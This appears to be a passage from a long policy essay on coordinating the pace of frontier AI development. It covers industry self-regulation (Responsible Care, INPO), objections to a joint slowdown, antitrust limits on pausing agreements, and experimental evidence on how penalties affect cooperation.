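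The severe penalties at the top help the mild measures at the bottom work. Suppose a regulator answers a developer's first breach with a warning, the second with a fine of 2, and the third with a suspension that costs 20. A developer that gains 1.5 from each breach has no reason to continue after the warning. One that gains 5 would ignore the warning and pay the fine every time if that were the worst penalty, but it will stop before the third breach to avoid suspension. The regulator may therefore never have to suspend anyone.

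The middle levels matter as well. A regulator that can only revoke licences will hesitate to do so over a minor breach, especially against a company on which hospitals or the armed forces depend. The company knows this and can safely ignore the threat.

However, a regulator that starts with persuasion lets a company keep the gain from its first breach. This is reasonable when most breaches are honest mistakes with reversible effects, but much less so when a single breach could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the regulator has to start with licences and halts.

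### The chemical industry without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the persuasion at the base of the enforcement pyramid but almost none of the penalties above it. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, started Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

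*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes that members had to follow, containing more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, plant safety and pollution. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by saving office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the reports, which nobody outside had to check. One member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

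King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies by sharing good practices and pressuring those that lagged behind, or poor performers might join for the good reputation and then do little.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly harmless solvent. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

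Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, as were firms that concentrated on chemicals, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members also tended to pollute more than similar firms, and in the main analysis they then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That result is weak evidence against a harmful effect, because the estimate relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis showed a benefit.

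The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in the early years, which would make their later progress look slower.

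Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised this study for not properly accounting for firms' choice of whether to join. If firms join because they find it hard to cut pollution, for example, the programme will look less effective than it is. They also distrusted the production figures used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

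To solve this, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the company, but that pressure should not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if the company uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana as well. An early version of the study found no average reduction in pollution intensity. The final version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year. The size of the effect depends on the method, but neither version found an average reduction.

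### Fewer accidents, but no cleaner air

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

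The larger figure needs caution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation of the research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after adjusting for the kinds of firm that joined, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The data contained 304 accidents serious enough to kill someone or put at least three people in hospital. There was no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

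If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the law and costs probably explain why. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals in the emissions database, so companies gained little by releasing less of them. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care mainly prompted companies to do what was already in their interest. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation should complement regulation.

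### Certification without consequences

The lack of outside checks was an obvious weakness. *Policing Pollution*, a 1994 report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the American association told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Third-party certification became compulsory for members in 2005.

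Researchers could test the effect of this change by comparing members and non-members before and after it. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made this comparison for emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

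In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business page, King has since argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third-party checks. The certification studies suggest that checks achieve little by themselves. An auditor can confirm that a company has the right procedures even if its emissions have not fallen, and a bad report has no effect unless someone acts on it.

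The law also came to require most of what the programme did. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what regulations required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. So the programme did not prevent regulation for long, and its members were increasingly certifying that they complied with the law.

Yet Responsible Care benefited the industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the programme began. Perhaps the public and investors correctly believed that the other firms had become safer. But King and Lenox had warned that membership could hide the difference between careful and careless companies. If that is what happened, the programme protected the industry's reputation without protecting the public,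 and gave each company less reason to worry about how the others behaved.

### Nuclear power and the regulator behind it

American nuclear operators had an even greater scare in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before then, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, many utility managers had treated a nuclear plant much like a coal or gas plant, watching its output and leaving the rest to others. After the accident, utility shares fell across the industry, and by 2008 regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant.

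The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its founding chairman said that an accident at any plant would affect all of them and "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that remark. In it, he describes a transformation in nuclear safety and attributes much of it to self-regulation.

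INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to fool. James Ellis, who ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, lists blunt language, numerical grades and follow-up action among the reasons INPO works. Each plant's chief executive hears the inspectors' findings, so lower-level managers cannot hide them. The grades are confidential, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes.

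The chief executives also put pressure on each other. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how INPO shows them a ranking of the industry's performance, from best to worst, in a closed session every year. A low ranking embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion probably matters most, and they have good reason to be annoyed, since his plant could ruin theirs. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways of holding operators to account, so a poor performer may lose money as well as standing.

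INPO relies on the threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect it, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. INPO can spend most of its time on advice and peer pressure because an operator that ignores it risks an NRC inspection or shutdown.

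The National Academies note that in the early 1980s the NRC also considered stricter regulation of how operators managed their plants, while the industry was taking charge of its own training and management assessments. This combination of threatened rules and self-regulation fits Segerson and Miceli's model well.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 to 160 chemical firms, many of them competitors | A smaller number of utilities with little competition |
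| Who checks performance | Each company checks itself | Inspection teams with staff from other utilities |
| Peer pressure | Meetings at which leading firms press others to improve | Performance ranking before chief executives |
| Cost of doing badly | Embarrassment, with no expulsions | Lower standing, insurance costs, possible action by the NRC |
| Evidence | Comparisons with non-members | Case studies without a comparison group |

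INPO's reputation is stronger than the evidence that it improved safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that almost all firms in a concentrated industry usually join such a programme at the same time, so there is no one to compare them with. Reactors may have become safer because of INPO, because of new NRC rules, or because the accident had scared the industry. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of nuclear power and finance, still attribute part of the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk to INPO's comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives.

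Some critics thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was too lenient. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, even the leading example of self-regulation backed by a strong regulator was at risk of losing that backing. Large companies may also capture the rules for their own benefit, which is one reason some people oppose coordinating AI development at all.

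### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers, like nuclear operators, are few enough that it is practical to inspect them all and their chief executives can know each other. An industry body for AI could, like INPO, grade its members, share the rankings only among them, and send its reports directly to their chief executives. Insurers could charge developers with bad grades more, although they can't usefully insure against a disaster that would cost more than their own assets.

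The main difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. Utilities mostly served separate areas, so one plant's safety improvements took no customers from another, and a utility gave up little by lending an engineer to inspect a distant reactor. An AI developer's engineers would learn a rival's methods and plans while inspecting its models. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders" as enforcers, and independent evaluators would probably suit AI better than staff lent by competitors. Antitrust law may also limit what developers can do to punish each other, as it did in chemicals.

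Competition also affects whether developers are each other's hostages. A reactor accident hurt every operator, but an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident. Suppose an accident at one of six developers sends business worth 10 to the other five, or 2 each. If the accident also costs each of them 3 in lost public trust and new regulation, each is worse off by 1 and has a reason to help prevent it. If most people blame only the company responsible, and the cost to each of the others is only 1, each gains 1 overall.

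Other competitive industries offer some evidence that the shared loss can be larger. Barnett and King cite a study in which a drug recall by one company reduced the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. But these were falls in share prices after limited failures, and we can't infer from them how customers would respond to an accident with AI. A catastrophe large enough to end the industry would certainly hurt every developer, but it would come too late for them to learn to cooperate.

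If outsiders can tell safe developers from unsafe ones, a careless developer can no longer benefit from the industry's good reputation. But its accidents also harm other developers less, so they have less reason to police it. An AI industry with good public evaluations would therefore depend less on peer pressure and more on customers, courts and regulators punishing each company for its own failures.

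Those evaluations need something to measure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no obvious equivalent of toxic emissions that developers could measure and report. Compulsory reports of serious incidents and near misses would help show whether members of a voluntary programme were safer than other developers, though companies with better monitoring would at first appear to have more incidents.

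Finally, an AI standards body would need a regulator that can stop a dangerous project, or it would look more like Responsible Care than INPO. The threat of a later law is a poor substitute if AI advances quickly. Suppose a rule would cost each developer 10, and developers think it has a 40% chance of passing. The expected cost is 4. If they also think there is a 75% chance that the race will be over before the rule takes effect, the expected cost falls to 1, and so does the most that any of them will spend to prevent the rule.

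## The case against coordinating the pace of AI

An industry body with a strong regulator behind it is useful only if frontier developers ought to slow down together. Opponents of coordination think they should not. Several accept that AI is dangerous in some ways, but expect a joint slowdown to do more harm than good, to help rival countries, or to protect the companies that ask for it.

### What delay would cost

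In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he said medicine was in the "stone age" and expected people and machines to work together to find new cures and solve the problems of nuclear fusion.

The strength of this argument depends on how bad the worst case is and whether delay would help prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that mature AI would save a million lives a year and pacing delays it by one year, so a million people die who would have been saved. If the catastrophe pacing guards against would kill all eight billion people, pacing has to cut its chance by only 0.0125 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as the delay loses. If the worst realistic disaster would kill ten million, pacing has to cut the chance by 10 points,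 which is a lot to expect from a one-year delay. People who care equally about human life can therefore disagree completely about pacing if they disagree about either question.

The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023) that the proposed six-month pause would accomplish very little and that politicians might extend it indefinitely, since nobody had specified what proof would allow work to resume. If a one-year delay became ten years, both thresholds above would rise tenfold. In the ten-million case, the delay would then break even only if it prevented a disaster that was otherwise certain.

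Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, make a similar objection to a bill to halt data centre construction, which Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. They argue that limiting computing power doesn't give safety work more time and only rations progress through politics. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume in their model that safety advances by itself while firms wait. The objection is therefore good against any pause that leaves safety research unfunded, but weaker against a delay that developers use for testing and security.

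Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, objects to restricting models at all. In AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalls telling a White House official in the previous administration that regulating models meant "regulating math". By his account, the official replied that the government could do that, as it had with nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz points out that the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway, down to the trigger mechanism, and he considers restricting knowledge dangerous in general. His example is good evidence that secrecy fails, but pacing doesn't require secrecy, and training a frontier model takes many chips as well as mathematics.

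### A rival that keeps going

Cowen's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (March 2026) argues that if the American government gave in to the temptation to slow AI development, the country's enemies would not do the same. TBPN Digest's summary of the article, also titled *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), reports that he also opposed nationalising AI, on grounds of organisational capacity rather than ideology. *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (Horowitz and Ulevitch, 2026) treats technological leadership as essential to a country's global influence as well as its growth.

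By August, Cowen thought that "not much" could stop AI or slow it significantly. This is consistent with his warning about losing the race, because one country can slow itself down without slowing the world. He also acknowledged that the exact speed would vary with economic and political circumstances, which advocates of pacing are trying to change.

The American and Chinese governments both rejected Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked companies, and eventually countries, to slow down together. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some Americans fear a slowdown would hand the lead to China, while some Chinese commentators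 fear it would lock in the American lead. They can hardly both be right, but either fear is enough to prevent an agreement. Amodei replies that companies in democratic countries could coordinate first and still keep their lead. That works only if the lead is longer than the delay, and a later section discusses how a leader's pause affects a rival state.

### Rules that keep newcomers out

Large companies sometimes ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) cites the nineteenth-century railroads, which used federal regulation to guarantee their profits. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims that Biden officials told him at meetings in Washington that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he should not fund AI start-ups.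 This is one side's recollection, and Andreessen's firm makes money from start-ups.

If audits, security and compliance staff cost every developer $50 million a year, a company that earns $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one that earns $100 million would spend half. A government can avoid most of this harm by exempting small firms. Answering the charge in a post on X, Amodei noted that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has a $500 million revenue threshold. At the costs assumed here, no company above that threshold would spend more than 10% of its revenue on compliance. He added that the form of pacing Anthropic would prefer would restrain only the very best models and let challengers catch up, including developers of open-weight models.

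That answers much of the charge, but if the least careful developer determines the risk, an exempt challenger that reaches dangerous capabilities puts everyone at risk. A threshold based on a model's capabilities or training cost would cover such a developer sooner than one based on revenue. But it would also cover open models once they became powerful enough, and their developers cannot withdraw or update every copy after release. Horowitz considers open models critical for security, innovation and competition (*Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode; Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). I don't see a rule that would satisfy him and also cover every dangerous model.

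Critics also object to who would do the checking. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. AI Central makes the related complaint that the White House accord of September 2026 may turn procedures its signatories already follow into law for everyone else.

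In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, should test frontier models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises the plan but still predicts that Anthropic's associates will end up in control. A licensing agency could prevent this by refusing evaluators with financial or family ties to a developer and assigning the others itself, so that no company chose its own evaluator. But few people are qualified, and many of them have worked with one another.

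### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually so that they can sell less at a higher price. AI developers could benefit similarly by agreeing to release new models less often. Suppose two developers would each spend 3 on a new model that mainly takes customers from the other, so that neither ends up with more revenue. If they agree to skip these models, they save 6 between them, while users lose improvements worth 8. If the models would also have brought a 1% chance of a disaster costing outsiders 1,000, the agreement also spares outsiders an expected loss of 10.

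| Effect of agreeing to skip the new models | No danger | 1% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | +6 | +6 |
| Users | −8 | −8 |
| Outsiders | 0 | +10 |
| Everyone together | −2 | +8 |

The developers sign the same contract and make the same profit whether or not the agreement prevents harm to outsiders. The agreement is worthwhile only if it prevents such harm, and a judge cannot tell from the contract whether it does.

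A slowdown might also cost developers money. If better models mostly bring in new customers, developers lose revenue by waiting, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that case, an agreement to slow down would be a poor way for developers to collude for profit.

### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must first show an agreement. A developer that pauses by itself has not made one, and courts do not treat competitors as conspirators merely for watching and adapting to each other. Unspoken cooperation in a repeated game is therefore legal.

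If there is an agreement, the court decides how to judge it. It condemns a few kinds, including price fixing, dividing up markets and limiting output, "per se", meaning without hearing any justification, because they are almost always harmful. It judges most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Amodei's proposal includes possible limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that a court could see such pacing as a limit on output. If the court found that the agreement had no other purpose, they think even a compelling safety justification would probably fail.

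The rule of reason might not protect the agreement either. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Developers could reply that the engineers' clients were buying the engineering, whereas an AI catastrophe would largely harm people who had bought nothing. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal agencies decline to, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

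The design of a pause makes a large difference. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate precautions. Felstead (2025) assesses four versions of this scheme in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
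|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, and pauses when any developer's model fails | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Pausing agreement | They contract with each other to pause | High |
| Legal requirement | They obey a law | None |

The notification, monitoring and penalties for defecting that make a pause credible are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A developer that pauses alone avoids this problem but has no assurance that its rivals will follow. Only a pause required by law is both legal and enforceable, so opponents who object to both a private agreement and a law leave developers to rely on goodwill and self-interest.

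### Joint work that is safer

Developers have more freedom to cooperate on research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 ensures that courts judge joint research ventures and standards bodies by the rule of reason. Participants that notify the government can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings. It doesn't grant immunity, and it excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict what participants sell, and unnecessary exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing. The Act probably covers two developers that design a test together, but probably not an agreement between them to delay their products until the products pass it.

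Felstead thinks shared tests and incident reports are unlikely to cause serious antitrust problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models. Access to unreleased models would reveal more about safety, but might also reveal launch dates and product plans, which competitors could use to coordinate. An independent tester could pass on the safety findings and withhold the rest. Technical standards are easier to defend if any developer can use them and help write them, since a standard that only incumbents can meet becomes another barrier to entry.

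Regulators could make the limits clearer. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The old guidelines normally presumed a collaboration lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, a presumption that would be useless for frontier AI. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March 2026 that new guidance should put good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could go further by creating an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cybersecurity threats.

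### The dispute over a waiver

After his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a post, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told him and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without one. Sacks argued in the same post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and did not need a cartel. He added that customers already wanted predictable models and that product liability gave both companies a selfish reason to be careful.

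Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was just as doubtful about an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in the Indian Express, quotes his personal opinion that companies wanting both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller broadly agreed in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law left room for joint safety work.

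These people were partly answering different questions. Lehane and Miller are probably right that developers can already discuss safety and share tests, but that doesn't mean they can agree to slow down. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission to talk, and it deserves more suspicion.

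Sacks was right that a developer can slow down alone, at least a little. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, so six weeks is about a third of that doubling time. Anthropic argued in an earlier essay that a longer pause by one company would mainly change which company led. With two companies at the frontier, each can still wait for the other to slow down first.

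### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Profit is the most useful thing to look at. In the example above, the two developers save 6 by skipping their new models. If the agreement required them to spend that 6 on safety research and testing, their only gain would be protection from a disaster, and companies that just wanted higher profits would have no reason to sign. This requirement would also help pay for the safety work that a pause is supposed to allow. Regulators should also check whether prices rise during the slowdown, since a safety agreement has no need to mention prices or customers.

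Any developer should also be able to join the agreement on the same terms. Small firms should be exempt until their models approach the dangerous level, and no developer should lose access to chips or customers because it arrived late. New competitors threaten a cartel by undercutting it, but a safety agreement should include every capable developer.

A public authority also has to be able to stop the arrangement. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption for sharing information and assistance on frontier risks, under which the Justice Department and the FTC could ask a court to block anticompetitive conduct. Felstead would allow a joint pause only for narrowly defined safety reasons and through a transparent, time-limited process open to review. An outside test should trigger the pause, so that companies can't declare an emergency for commercial reasons. The agreement should specify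 in advance which results will end it. This would answer Cowen's 2023 question. It should also expire on a fixed date unless the authority finds that the danger remains.

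## Do penalties strengthen or weaken the will to cooperate?

A safety agreement between AI developers needs some penalty for those that break it, even if it has an outside trigger and an expiry date. But people sometimes cooperate less once there is a penalty for not cooperating, an effect economists call crowding out. If developers react this way, the loss of goodwill will partly offset the effect of the penalty. Most models of AI races leave this out and assume that a penalty adds to whatever reasons a developer already had for being careful.

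### Four players and a shared project

Economists study this with a public-goods game, which has the same structure as the six developers' prisoner's dilemma but different numbers. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens and decide simultaneously how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, or 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider gets 44 and the others get 24 each.

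Players usually start out fairly generous, but most eventually stop contributing. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the endowment. By the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that selfishness only partly explains why contributions fall. Many people want to contribute if others do, but slightly less than the others give. If everyone gives 10 tokens at first and then 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to 1.3 tokens each by the tenth round, even though nobody wanted the project to fail.

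### When players can punish each other

Fehr and Gächter then let players see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. The 112 students behaved very differently from how selfish players would. A selfish player would never punish in the last round and, reasoning backward from there, would not punish earlier either, so the option to punish would make no difference.

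| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group for ten rounds, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group for ten rounds, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped when punishment became possible and dropped when it ended, whichever condition came first. Players punished the least generous most heavily. In the stable groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two thirds of that round's earnings. Punishment also raised contributions in a 2002 follow-up in which no two players met twice, so punishers could not expect to benefit later from a target's improved behaviour. Fehr and Gächter think anger at free riders makes the threat of punishment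 credible. They also expected the threat to reassure players who would cooperate if others did, much as a small fine reassures developers in the all-or-nothing game.

In "The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions" (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group without sanctions. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90% had joined the group with sanctions and were contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly zero.

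This suggests that people who dislike penalties may come to want them after seeing the results. However, each group kept the proceeds of its own project, so players who avoided the group with sanctions missed the benefits of its cooperation. A safety agreement protects even developers that stay out, so its members would need something else to withhold, such as shared testing tools, computing power or access to a market.

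Laboratory experiments may also overstate the benefits of punishment. According to *Punishment*, a 2019 review, most studies that link the option to punish with more cooperation do not let the targets retaliate. The review also cites signs that researchers were more likely to publish favourable results. Defectors sometimes respond to light punishment but not harsh punishment, and sometimes they respond only in early rounds.

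Punishment also uses up money, so penalties are worth most when people rarely have to impose them. In a common version of the game, each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, for a total of 4. The group earns 48 more tokens per round when everyone contributes fully than when no one contributes, so twelve points per round would cancel the gain.

### Penalties that backfired

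The best-known case of crowding out comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's "A Fine Is a Price" (2000). They counted late pick-ups at ten Israeli day-care centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for coming at least ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. Late pick-ups at these centres rose to almost twice their earlier level, and they stayed there after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

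One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. An AI company could draw the same conclusion from a published list of small fines, especially if it had previously feared something vaguer and more severe. The results from the last four weeks suggest that trying a weak penalty first is risky, because goodwill may not return after the penalty is removed.

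In "Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out" (2000), Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis studied a weakly enforced rule in three Colombian villages. In groups of eight, villagers decided how much time to spend gathering firewood, knowing that more gathering would erode the soil and spoil their water. Without any rule, they gathered less than was in their selfish interest. Some groups then faced a quota imposed from outside, with a fine for exceeding it but only about a one in 16 chance of inspection per round. Standard theory predicted that even this quota would help a little. The villagers held back at first, but then moved towards the purely selfish amount. Groups with no quota whose members could talk to each other did better.

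Talk may be a serious alternative to punishment in other settings too. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high cooperation over many rounds without any punishment. But players in both experiments were dividing modest sums, and a message may do less when defecting is worth billions.

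People can also use penalties against those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the public-goods game with 1,120 students in 16 places for "Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" (2008). When players could punish, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some places, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This was more common where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating. The same researchers reanalysed the data in "Culture and Cooperation" (2010) and found that behaviour was largely similar within each of six cultural regions but differed greatly between them.

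These results are a reason not to let rival AI developers, or rival states, punish each other at their own discretion. A participant could use complaints and inspections to slow a careful competitor. An enforcer that has to publish evidence of a breach before imposing a penalty would be harder to misuse in this way.

Whether the enforcer profits from punishing also matters. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, a 2025 study whose first experiment had 950 participants, gave one player $20 to keep or split equally with a second player, while a third could take $5 or $10 away from the first. In some versions, the first player knew that the third would earn a bonus for punishing. Cooperation became less stable in those versions, presumably because a penalty from someone who profits from it is weak evidence that the target did wrong. Alalawi and colleagues' idea of paying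 regulators for each unsafe developer they catch could make penalties suspect in the same way. Their other remedy, in which regulators lose business if they have a bad record, carries less of this risk because it does not reward them for finding guilt.

### Who chose the rule, and how much it hurts

"Achieving Compliance When Legal Sanctions Are Non-Deterrent" (Tyran and Feld, 2006) compared laws that players voted for with laws imposed on them. Players in groups of three could each gain 10 tokens by keeping their whole endowment of 20 instead of contributing it to the group. A severe law fined players 14 tokens if they contributed less than everything, so even a selfish player did better by contributing. A mild law fined them only 4, so a selfish player still did better by keeping everything. Almost everyone complied when the experimenters imposed the severe law, but imposing the mild law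 made little difference. Players contributed much more under the mild law when they had voted for it themselves.

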